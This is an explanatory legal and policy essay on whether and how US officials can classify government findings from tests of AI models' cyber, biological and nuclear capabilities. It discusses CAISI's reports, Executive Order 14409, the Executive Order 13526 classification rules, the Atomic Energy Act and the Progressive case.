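# Legal limits on classifying government findings about dangerous AI capabilities

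## Government tests of dangerous AI capabilities and the rules on secrecy

The American and British governments run capability evaluations, which test AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, chiefly breaking into computer systems and helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The findings would interest both a hospital choosing software and a criminal choosing a tool, so the government has to decide who gets to see them. It can publish them, withhold them without any formal decision, or classify them. Classifying them means formally deciding that they must stay secret because their disclosure would damage national security. In the United States, Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) limits who may classify information and for what reasons. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, made part of the government's AI testing classified.

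### What an evaluation produces

Much of what outsiders know about US testing comes from the reports of one small unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In a cyber evaluation, CAISI's staff give a model a computer environment, a set of tools and a task, and score how far it gets. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created one such test, ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes the procedure. The model receives a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can from that flaw. Its score is the percentage of available "flags" it captures. Each flag marks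 a stage of success, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

Other tests combine many steps. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. From that single success, the two institutes concluded that it is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. They added that the simulation has no active defenders,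 no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the end that its builders deliberately included.

What a finding reveals depends partly on the test's settings. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores measure the most those models could do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. It tests safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten ExploitBench tasks, and it answered sensitive biological questions at a higher rate than the American models in the comparison. The biology test measured only whether a model complied and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct, so a high score does not show that a model can help anyone make a weapon.

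Scores are the simplest kind of finding, and testers often combine many of them into one judgement. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, CAISI (2026) pooled results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models using a method borrowed from school exam marking. The method assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the recorded successes and failures. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI summarised this result by placing DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Readers can learn from this summary how far behind the model is without learning how to attack a computer.

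A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a run, and after a successful run on ExploitBench it contains a working exploit. CAISI's published reports, by contrast, consist of scores, charts and descriptions of method. An evaluation on live software can also reveal a vulnerability that nobody has repaired yet, and testers find weaknesses in the AI models themselves. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI.

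Uplift is the amount that a model adds to what a person could do without it. It can differ widely between a novice, who may lack the basics, and an expert, who may need help with only one hard step. A finding of uplift is therefore a judgement about both the people and the model. Methods for reaching such findings are still changing, and on November 24, 2026, the agency asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

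### CAISI's reports and the halt of June 2026

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn the institute into CAISI, which would be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. CAISI published voluntarily, since those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities (Transformer).

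CAISI's best-known reports were on Chinese models. On September 30, 2025, it released an evaluation of several DeepSeek models under a headline about their "shortcomings and risks". It released its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026. DeepSeek had reported results that put the model about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, based partly on tests that nobody outside CAISI had seen. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 32% on a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

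The unit was already in political difficulty by then. In April the White House had removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. In May an announcement that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI disappeared from the government's website. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* confirms the company's partnership with CAISI.

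Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed "people familiar with the matter", reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The same people said CAISI was still testing models internally. The White House's spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in the statement the Journal printed, but spoke of agencies "working closely together". The article also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Nobody in it describes the instruction as a classification decision, which is legally different from an order not to publish.

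On June 26 Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and to the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, about the reported halt. The letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) can be evidence of how Congress saw the matter, but it does not independently confirm the halt, because its source is the Journal's article. Budd welcomed the role of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and cyber agency, and made the modest request that the administration let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His main argument was that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

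The reports published next do not fit a complete ban. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, and the joint report on Kimi K3 came out on July 23, with an update on August 12. The deadline for carrying out the testing provisions of Executive Order 14409 was August 1, so both reports appeared while the reported halt should still have been in effect. Perhaps officials had lifted it or made exceptions. Both reports covered Chinese models whose developers had released their weights, or were about to, so that anyone could run them, and the halt may have been aimed at assessments of American models. No public document settles this. The July reports also disclosed quite a lot about American models. The GLM-5.2 report includes a table of ExploitBench scores, with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview with its system safeguards off, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Anyone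 who argues that a leading American model's cyber score is too dangerous to disclose has to explain why CAISI could publish these.

In the autumn the government renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change was part of a wider relabelling. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017, had its new title by September 30, 2026. An Associated Press story of November 8, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the unit "has stopped publishing its research", that it had no permanent leader, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports had ceased. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The unit's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

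CAISSI seems to still publish guidance on method but to have published no assessment of a named model since the summer, or none that is easy to find. "Stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. NIST released the draft on uplift sixteen days after the story, and its news list from mid-November opens with a CAISSI document on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. The newest model assessment on that list is the Kimi K3 report, but the list is an unreliable guide to what is missing because it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment. That assessment is the latest item under the news heading of the unit's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in a copy from late November.

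According to the same page, the unit is responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "unclassified" makes sense only in light of Executive Order 14409, which set up classified testing elsewhere.

### What Executive Order 14409 makes classified

The order's official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 is the part that concerns findings. It gives the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Secretary of Homeland Security 60 days to complete two tasks. The War Department acts through the Director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the head of its cyber agency, CISA. Commerce has only a consulting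 role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Section 3(a) requires the three departments to set up and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how capable AI models are at advanced cyber work. The process must also produce the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Section 3(b) requires the departments to design a voluntary framework for companies. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

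| Element of section 3 | Does the text call it classified? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Yes | Treasury, War through the NSA, Homeland Security through CISA |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Not separately, though it comes out of the classified process | The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| Assessments of particular models | Not separately; the departments share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The same three departments |
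| Voluntary framework | No; access to models comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms | The same three departments, with developers |

The word "classified" appears once in the section, before "benchmarking process". A government lawyer would probably argue that the results of a classified process are also classified. That reading is possible, and it is the most likely one for the threshold, since a company that knew the exact threshold could train a model to stop just below it. But it is hard to reconcile with the instruction to share assessments with AI developers and researchers, many of whom have no security clearance. To share anything with those people, the government would have to clear them or prepare a version without the secrets. The drafters evidently expected at least some results to be shared outside the classified system.

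The confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms in section 3(b) protect a developer's model while the government has access to it. Any company would ask for such terms, and they do not make the framework or its paperwork classified.

The order is not entirely clear about who decides. It gives the Director of the NSA "such a determination", and the nearest thing in the text that this phrase could refer to is the threshold. Budd took it to mean that the Director also decides when to share assessments. That is possible, but sharing is one of the duties the order gives to all three departments. Section 3(b) has developers ask "the Federal Government" for a ruling on whether a particular model is over the threshold, and it names no official. The Congressional Research Service observed in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model at all.

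The classified process in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, and the order never mentions biology or chemistry. The government may be able to classify a finding that a model helps people grow a pathogen, but it will have to justify doing so on other grounds. Even for cyber findings, the order also favors some disclosure. Section 2(d) creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to discover and check software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. A vulnerability found by an AI model is among the most dangerous findings an evaluation can produce, and the order provides for repairing it, which means telling at least the people who maintain the software.

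Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create compulsory licensing of AI models, and a closing clause requires agencies to carry out the whole order "consistent with applicable law". For classification, that law is chiefly the 2009 order, which requires a level of secrecy and a description of the harm disclosure would do before information counts as classified. Section 3 provides neither. An agency that wants to keep an evaluation secret therefore cannot rely on the phrase "classified benchmarking process" alone, because someone must still classify the information.

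### The law of classification in outline

Presidents make most American classification law. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first modern executive order on classification in 1940, and new orders have frequently repealed the policies of earlier ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Congress has passed statutes on narrower matters, such as punishing people who disclose codes or the names of covert agents. In 1994 it also wrote into law the existing practice of having the president take the lead in setting the rules on access. As of late 2026, no president appears to have replaced Executive Order 13526 or amended it in a way that would alter the rules below. But a president can change them by signing a new order, so anyone with a current case should check the Federal Register before relying on them.

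The order allows three levels of classification, based on the expected damage to national security. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause damage," Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. At every level, the official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. Except where a statute provides otherwise, agencies may not use any other term to identify classified information, so marking a report "sensitive" or "official use only" does not make it classified.

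Information first becomes classified through original classification. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates may do this, along with officials to whom they have delegated the power in writing. The order calls such a person an original classification authority. The information must be owned by, produced by or for, or controlled by the government, and it must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or infrastructure vulnerabilities. The official must also set a date or event on which the secrecy ends.

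Derivative classification applies an earlier classification decision to new material, and far more people can do it. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified information in a new document must carry over the old markings, and needs no original classification authority to do so. The same goes for staff who follow a classification guide, a document in which an agency lists in advance what is classified in a subject, at what level and for how long. Suppose the NSA had a guide under which any test result above a certain score is Secret. An analyst who wrote up such a result would mark it Secret without asking whether releasing that particular score would hurt anyone. That decision would already have been made in the guide, which under Obama's order needs the personal written approval of an official with the authority to classify at that level. If testing under Executive Order 14409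 becomes regular work, most secrecy markings on its findings will probably be derivative, and anyone checking whether a marking is lawful will have to trace it back to the original decision. Obama's order makes this a little easier by requiring derivative classifiers to give a name or personal identifier and, when they draw on several sources, to list them.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US agency and sue if the agency withholds them. Exemption 1 lets an agency withhold information that is properly classified under an executive order, so a requester can ask a judge to decide whether the classification followed the order's rules. The plaintiff in a 2026 lawsuit over secret AI review records is doing this.

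Someone who has to decide whether to classify a finding, or to judge a decision that an official has already made, can take the questions in this order:

1. Did an official with original classification authority decide that the finding is secret, or did someone apply a marking that leads back to such a decision? And is the information the government's own, or at least under its control?
2. Does the finding fit one of the order's categories, and can the official describe the damage that its disclosure would do?
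3. Did the official classify it for a purpose that the order forbids, such as hiding an error or sparing an agency embarrassment?
4. Which parts of the evaluation report contain the secret, and which parts can the agency release?
5. If nobody classified the finding, does the agency have some other legal ground for keeping it back?
6. Who can hear an objection: an official or panel inside the government, a committee of Congress, or a court?

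## Who may classify a finding, and whose findings can be classified

Section 1.1(a) of the White House's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets four conditions for classifying information for the first time, and a finding has to meet all of them. The first is that an original classification authority makes the decision. The second is that the US government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it for the government, or controls it. The other two concern the category of information and the expected damage. A result that the NSA's own staff produce will usually meet the first two conditions. They are harder to meet when CAISI runs the test, because nobody there appears to have the power to classify, and when a company runs it, because the result may not be the government's to classify.

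### The officials who hold the authority

On the day he signed the order, Obama also signed a list of the officials who could use it, the White House's *Original Classification Authority* (2009). These entries matter most for AI findings:

| Official on the 2009 list | Highest level | Connection with AI findings |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Top Secret | Oversees the NSA |
| Secretary of Homeland Security | Top Secret | Oversees CISA |
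| Secretary of the Treasury | Top Secret | Shares responsibility for the classified benchmarking process |
| Secretary of Energy | Top Secret | Nuclear weapons and the national laboratories |
| Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Top Secret | Advises on the benchmarking process |
| Secretary of Commerce | Secret | Oversees NIST and CAISI |
| Secretary of Health and Human Services | Secret | Public health and biological research |

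Neither the NSA nor NIST is on the list. Heading an agency does not by itself confer original classification authority, since the same document requires agency heads who lack it to refer their information to someone who has it. The NSA's authority therefore has to come from the Secretary of Defense, who may delegate it up to Top Secret. The agency almost certainly has such a delegation, because its staff mark documents by reference to the NSA's own classification manual, and an official with original authority must approve such a manual.

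Anyone checking a particular marking should still ask for the delegation, which must be in writing and identify the official by name or position. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, which implements the 2009 order, requires agencies to report their delegations at least once a year to the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. The official must also have had training within the past calendar year. An agency head is supposed to suspend the authority of anyone who misses the training without a waiver.

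Executive Order 14409 does not give anyone the power to classify findings. It has the Director of the NSA determine the threshold for a covered frontier model, but deciding that a model is powerful is different from deciding that disclosing its score would damage national security. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA both helps set the benchmarks and makes the final decision on which models meet them. If the Director holds delegated classification authority, he can also classify the result. The 2009 order does not require a different person to do each job, so this concentration of power is a reason for outside review but not a legal defect.

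Like the NSA, CISA is not on the list, though its parent department is. The Department of Homeland Security's *Classified National Security Information* lets the Secretary and the Chief Security Officer delegate only to officials with a "demonstrable and continuing need" for the authority, and those officials must attend training within 60 days. The National Cyber Director could not have been on the list, because Congress created the office in 2021, so any power he has to classify must come from a later designation or delegation. He is one of the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Without original authority, he could pass on an instruction not to publish but could not classify the findings.

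The Commerce Department has much less classification authority than the departments that run the benchmarking process. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary and specifically authorised subordinates may classify information as Confidential or Secret, but no one in the department may originally classify anything as Top Secret. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Information Security and Classification Management* lists only three people with this authority: the Secretary, the Director for Security, and a deputy under secretary in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. None of them works at NIST. The page is undated, so there may be a newer delegation, but on this evidence CAISI's director cannot originally classify a finding at any level.

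The U.S. Department of Commerce could ask for more classification authority. The head of an agency that wants original authority, or a higher level of it, must send the Information Security Oversight Office a request with a specific justification, and the office has 30 days to forward it to the president with a recommendation. The department had little reason to ask until 2026. In 2012 it reviewed seven years of its classification decisions and found that all of them were derivative, and most of its officials with original authority agreed to give it up.

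### How staff without the authority come to mark findings secret

Most people who mark documents as classified do so derivatively, from an existing marking or a classification guide. The rules require a guide to name the official responsible, "state precisely the elements of information to be protected" and give a reason for the classification. A guide can also list what is unclassified.

A guide for cyber evaluations might classify the threshold score and any working attack on unpatched software as Secret, and list the names of public benchmarks as unclassified. An analyst could then mark a report line by line without asking permission. A guide that classified "all results of AI evaluations" would be much harder to defend, because it would not identify specific elements of information and would treat a failed test on a public benchmark the same as a working attack on a power company's network.

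The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Security Information Classification Guide* (2024) is a general guide that allows no classification above Secret. The Director for Security approved it in May 2024. Its five tables cover administration, investigations, continuity of operations, foreign governments and intelligence. None of their titles mentions AI or technology testing, but an AI finding could still contain information that one of the tables covers, such as material from a foreign government. The guide describes the department as "largely a consumer" of classified information, and says its staff will rely mostly on markings that other agencies have applied.

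CAISI's staff could therefore produce a Secret report without a decision by anyone at Commerce. Suppose the NSA has classified a set of test questions and lends them to CAISI. A CAISI report that reproduces or reveals those questions has to carry the NSA's marking. If a report gives only the model's overall score and reveals nothing about the questions, the NSA's marking does not apply unless the NSA's guide separately classifies scores.

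If no guide covers a finding, staff must find an official who can decide whether to classify it. Under the Commerce guide, the absence of an item "does not imply it is Unclassified". Staff who think a finding meets the classification criteria must protect it at its likely level, mark it as pending review, and send it to the department's security office. Under a similar rule in the 2009 order, employees and contractors throughout the government must promptly send the information to an agency that has both an interest in the subject and the authority to classify it. That agency has 30 days to decide. If CAISI thought a finding was Top Secret, it would have to send it outside the Commerce Department.

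The pending mark protects the information while an official decides whether to classify it, but it is not a classification decision. The order sets no penalty for missing the deadline, so a finding could stay under a pending mark for months. If an old AI report has a pending mark, an authorised official may never have ruled on it.

The order classifies information rather than locations, so where testing happens does not determine whether a finding is classified either. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported in May that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments, meaning secure rooms and networks. Evaluators may need these because the test questions are secret or because intelligence officials take part. An ordinary score produced on a secure computer does not become Secret for that reason, although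 staff will have to review it before moving it to an unclassified computer.

### Four ways to produce a finding

An official can classify a finding only if it meets the condition about government ownership or control, which applies to the information rather than the model. In the first and easiest case, government staff test a company's model. The company still owns the model, but the government produced the score, the transcript and the report, and can classify them if they meet the other conditions. Testing the model does not by itself let the government classify the weights or control what the company learns independently. For example, if the NSA classifies a model's score on a public hacking benchmark, the company can run the same benchmark and publish its own result.

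A contractor's test leads to nearly the same answer, because the order covers information produced "for" the government. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would have the Defense Department hire federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, to test models against the secret benchmarks. Each center would write a classified report for the government stating whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or could not be placed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions* also treats contractors and their subcontractors as "employees" for classification purposes. But having a government contract does not turn a laboratory's unrelated research into government information.

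The opposite is true when a company tests its own model for itself, because it owns the results and no agency controls them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. If Anthropic learned this through its own testing, no official could have used the 2009 order to classify the finding, however alarming it was. The answer would change if the company had used classified test material or had run the tests under a government contract.

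The hard case is a company that tests its own model and then gives the results to the government under a voluntary agreement. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes the May 2026 agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for government testing, sometimes with a model's safeguards reduced or removed, and for sharing information so that the companies can improve their products. The companies and the government will presumably send each other results. Whether the government can classify what it receives depends on the meaning of "control", which the rules define only briefly as the power of the originating agency, or its successor, to "regulate access to the information".

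That wording helps the company, because an agency that receives a test report did not originate it, and possession alone gives the agency no authority over who else may read it. The 2009 order's referral rule also helps the company, because it applies to employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, and a company that merely volunteered its results may be none of these.

The government could also argue that if it asked for the test, the company produced the results "for" it. The agreement may also give an agency the right to decide who sees the copy in its files. And the order's definition of a confidential source includes an organization that gives the government national-security information expecting confidentiality, so its drafters clearly thought that some information from outsiders could become classified.

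Officials can most likely classify their own analysis of the company's results, and perhaps the copy of the results they hold, but not the company's original. The same number could then be Secret in an NSA file and public on the company's website. This would be legally possible but odd, and the official would struggle to explain what damage disclosing the government's copy could do.

### What non-disclosure terms can add

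An agreement can bar people from disclosing information that no official could classify. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 is supposed to contain such terms. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the White House told reporters the framework was complete by its deadline but would not describe its contents. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. That position is consistent with the law, because the government has no general duty to publish everything that is unclassified. But declining to publish the framework is different from claiming that it is secret on national-security grounds.

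Such terms mainly protect the company's model, but they could also bind the company. An agreement might forbid it to reveal the test questions, the government's score or the fact that a test took place. It might even require the company to get permission before publishing its own results. That last term would give the government a degree of control that the 2009 order alone does not. Government lawyers could then argue that the results were also under the government's "control" as the order defines it. A court might accept this argument, especially if the agreement gave an agency the final decision on access, but the definition's reference to the agency that originates the information would still be an obstacle.

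Breaking an ordinary non-disclosure agreement is a breach of contract, for which the government could sue or end the company's participation. It could not prosecute someone for revealing classified information if the information was never classified. Before company staff can receive a classified finding, they need security clearances and must sign the government's standard agreement for classified information, which continues to bind them after they leave the job. They may also face criminal charges if they disclose the finding.

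The Supreme Court has enforced a secrecy agreement even though the government did not claim that any classified information had been disclosed. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), it made a former CIA officer hand over his profits from a book he had published without submitting it for the review he had promised. Snepp had held a position of unusual trust, though, and an AI company negotiating a test under the voluntary framework is not much like an intelligence officer. The company can also refuse to join if it dislikes the terms.

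### Statutes that reach private information

Congress has given the government some power over information that the government does not own. The strongest example is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the 2009 order expressly leaves in force. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it. The definition does not require the government to own the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide that it is secret.

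The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. If a model in such a test works out a real detail of a weapon's design, the transcript is probably Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, even if a private company ran the test on its own computers. The Act's definition does not depend on who the author was, although no court appears to have decided whether a machine's output counts.

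A private tester might not know that the rule applied. To check the model's answer, the tester would have to compare it with information that only cleared people may see, and confirming that the answer was right could reveal the secret. These are strong practical reasons to involve the Energy Department before testing a model on weapon design. A pass rate alone is much less likely to be Restricted Data, since it contains no design information, but if the government produced it, an official might still be able to classify it under the 2009 order.

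Under the Atomic Energy Act, someone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for up to ten years, and someone who intends that result can go to prison for life. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. Congress has passed no comparable law for biology or hacking, so if a company discovers on its own that its model can help to grow a pathogen, that finding is not automatically classified, or "born secret."

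The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government a narrower power over private work, which applies to inventions disclosed in patent applications. The Patent and Trademark Office can show an application to defense agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison, while one who obeys can claim compensation. The office is part of the Commerce Department, which has no similar power over private test results.

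The Act could apply if someone tried to patent a new method for finding software flaws automatically or a new way of measuring what a model can do. It would rarely apply to a finding, because a statement that a model completed 17 steps of a simulated attack is not an invention, and if a company files no patent application, there is no application on which the office could impose an order.

### How far a court went in 1979

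The best-known attempt to use the Atomic Energy Act against a private author is *United States v. Progressive*. In early 1979 the *Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Energy Department concluded that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

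In March, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a bomb, which would also take a large industrial effort. But he found that it contained important ideas that were not publicly available together, and that it might help a country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. He decided that the possibility of nuclear war outweighed the harm of silencing a magazine. He also distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. He reasoned that those papers were historical, and that the government now had a statute specifically allowing an injunction, which it had lacked in the earlier case.

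A federal judge thus stopped a private citizen from publishing conclusions he had reached without access to secret files, which goes much further than the 2009 order. The ruling is weak authority because it was a preliminary order from a trial court, which other courts need not follow, and no higher court reviewed its reasoning. The magazine appealed, but in September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the *Progressive* published Morland's article that November. Courts have not decided whether Congress can constitutionally make a private person's own ideas secret from the moment they arise.

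The case gives the government some support for stopping a company from publishing a transcript in which its model explains the design of a nuclear weapon. It gives much less support for suppressing a cyber or biological finding, because Judge Warren relied partly on a statute that has no counterpart in those fields. To stop a company from announcing that its model can break into a bank's computers, the government would have to persuade a judge to forbid publication without such a statute, as it failed to do in the Pentagon Papers case.

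## Showing that disclosure would damage national security

Even when the right official makes the decision and the information is the government's own, section 1.1(a) of Executive Order 13526 sets two more conditions. The finding must fall within a category listed in section 1.4. The official must also determine that its unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and be able to identify or describe that damage. The categories are so broad that most serious AI findings fit at least one, so most disputes will be about the damage, especially what disclosure would add to what attackers, foreign governments and AI developers already know.

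### The categories in section 1.4

Obama listed eight categories. The examples on the right are hypothetical.

| Category in section 1.4 | AI finding that might fit |
|---|---|
| (a) Military plans, weapons systems or operations | How well a model plans a particular military operation |
| (b) Foreign government information | Test results that an ally shares in confidence |
| (c) Intelligence activities, sources or methods, or cryptology | A test scenario based on intercepted messages |
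| (d) Foreign relations or foreign activities, including confidential sources | An account of private talks with another government about a model |
| (e) Scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security | An estimate of how quickly models are improving at cyber-offence |
| (f) Government programs for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities | A model's success against a simulation of such a program |
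| (g) Vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, infrastructures, projects and the like, relating to national security | An unpatched flaw in power-grid software, or the government's secret test questions |
| (h) The development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction | Evidence that a model helps people make a biological weapon |

Category (g) will cover most cyber findings. An unpatched flaw in power grid software is a vulnerability of infrastructure in the ordinary sense. Secret test methods fit too, since they reveal the capabilities of a government project. But the vulnerability or capability must relate to national security, which the order defines as the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. A flaw in a video game does not qualify just because an AI model found it. A commercial model's general hacking skill is a less certain case. Government lawyers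 would probably call the model a system whose capabilities relate to national defense, and the wording could support that reading.

Biological results fit category (h) if they concern weapons. The order uses the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which includes biological and chemical weapons that can kill or injure a significant number of people. The White House text of George W. Bush's earlier order listed only "weapons of mass destruction", whereas Obama's order refers to their "development, production, or use". A test of whether a model helps someone plan how to produce a weapon clearly fits that wording. A high score on general laboratory questions may not, and an official who wanted to classify it would probably have to use category (e).

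Category (c) covers cases in which a test's scenario can be too sensitive to publish even though its score is harmless. For example, if analysts based a test on intercepted messages from a foreign hacking group, publishing the scenario could reveal the interception to the group.

The government has less to prove under category (b), because the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage. The term includes information that American agencies produce under a joint arrangement with another government, if the arrangement requires confidentiality. CAISI has tested models jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), so the presumption might cover an unpublished joint result. An official who relies on the presumption should be able to point to the arrangement's confidentiality requirement.

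A classified document must give a concise reason for its classification that at least cites the category, unless the reason would itself reveal a secret. This is the easiest part of the test to check. For example, citing category (h) on a report about browser flaws suggests that the classifier gave the marking little thought.

### Describing the damage

The order defines damage as harm to national defense or foreign relations that comes from unauthorised disclosure. Public alarm and a drop in an AI company's share price do not count. Because the harm must come from disclosure, the danger of the model itself is not enough. A model that can break into a hospital's network can do so whether or not anyone publishes its test score. To classify the score, an official has to explain what someone could do after reading it that they could not do before.

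Officials judging damage must consider the information's "sensitivity, value, utility, and provenance". Provenance, or where the information comes from, can support the government's case for classification even when similar facts are already public. An attacker may reasonably trust an NSA measurement more than the claims of a company with a product to sell. But the official would still have to say what harm that extra confidence would do.

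Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Classification*, an official need not describe the damage in writing when classifying information, but must be able to support the decision in writing if someone challenges it or demands access. The lack of a written description therefore does not prove that a classification is invalid. However, without one the official may have to reconstruct the reasons later, perhaps for a judge, so a short note made at the time is worthwhile.

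The order gives no test for distinguishing "damage" from "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". The U.S. Army's *Standardized Methodology for Making Classification Decisions*, a memorandum to the service's security staff, calls these descriptions "subjective". Aftergood (2006), who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, reported that the Army had developed a method and a tutorial to make the choice more consistent. Lieutenant General John Kimmons was optimistic in promising that the method would allow "an objective decision about a subjective issue", but a standard set of questions can at least make officials give comparable reasons.

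A useful description of the damage from disclosing an AI finding would identify who might exploit the information, what they would learn and what they could then do. For example, an official might write that a transcript contains a working attack on the controllers of pumps at naval bases, and that the manufacturer expects to repair the flaw in March. A reviewer could check each of those claims, which would not be possible if the official wrote only that "disclosure would reveal sensitive AI capabilities."

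Under the regulations, officials deciding when secrecy should end must first look for a date or event within ten years at which the information will lose its sensitivity. For the description of the pump controllers, the release of a patch is such an event. If officials cannot find a date or event, they ordinarily choose ten years, and in some cases up to 25. Information that would clearly reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for up to 75 years, but a model's score on a hacking test falls far outside that exception.

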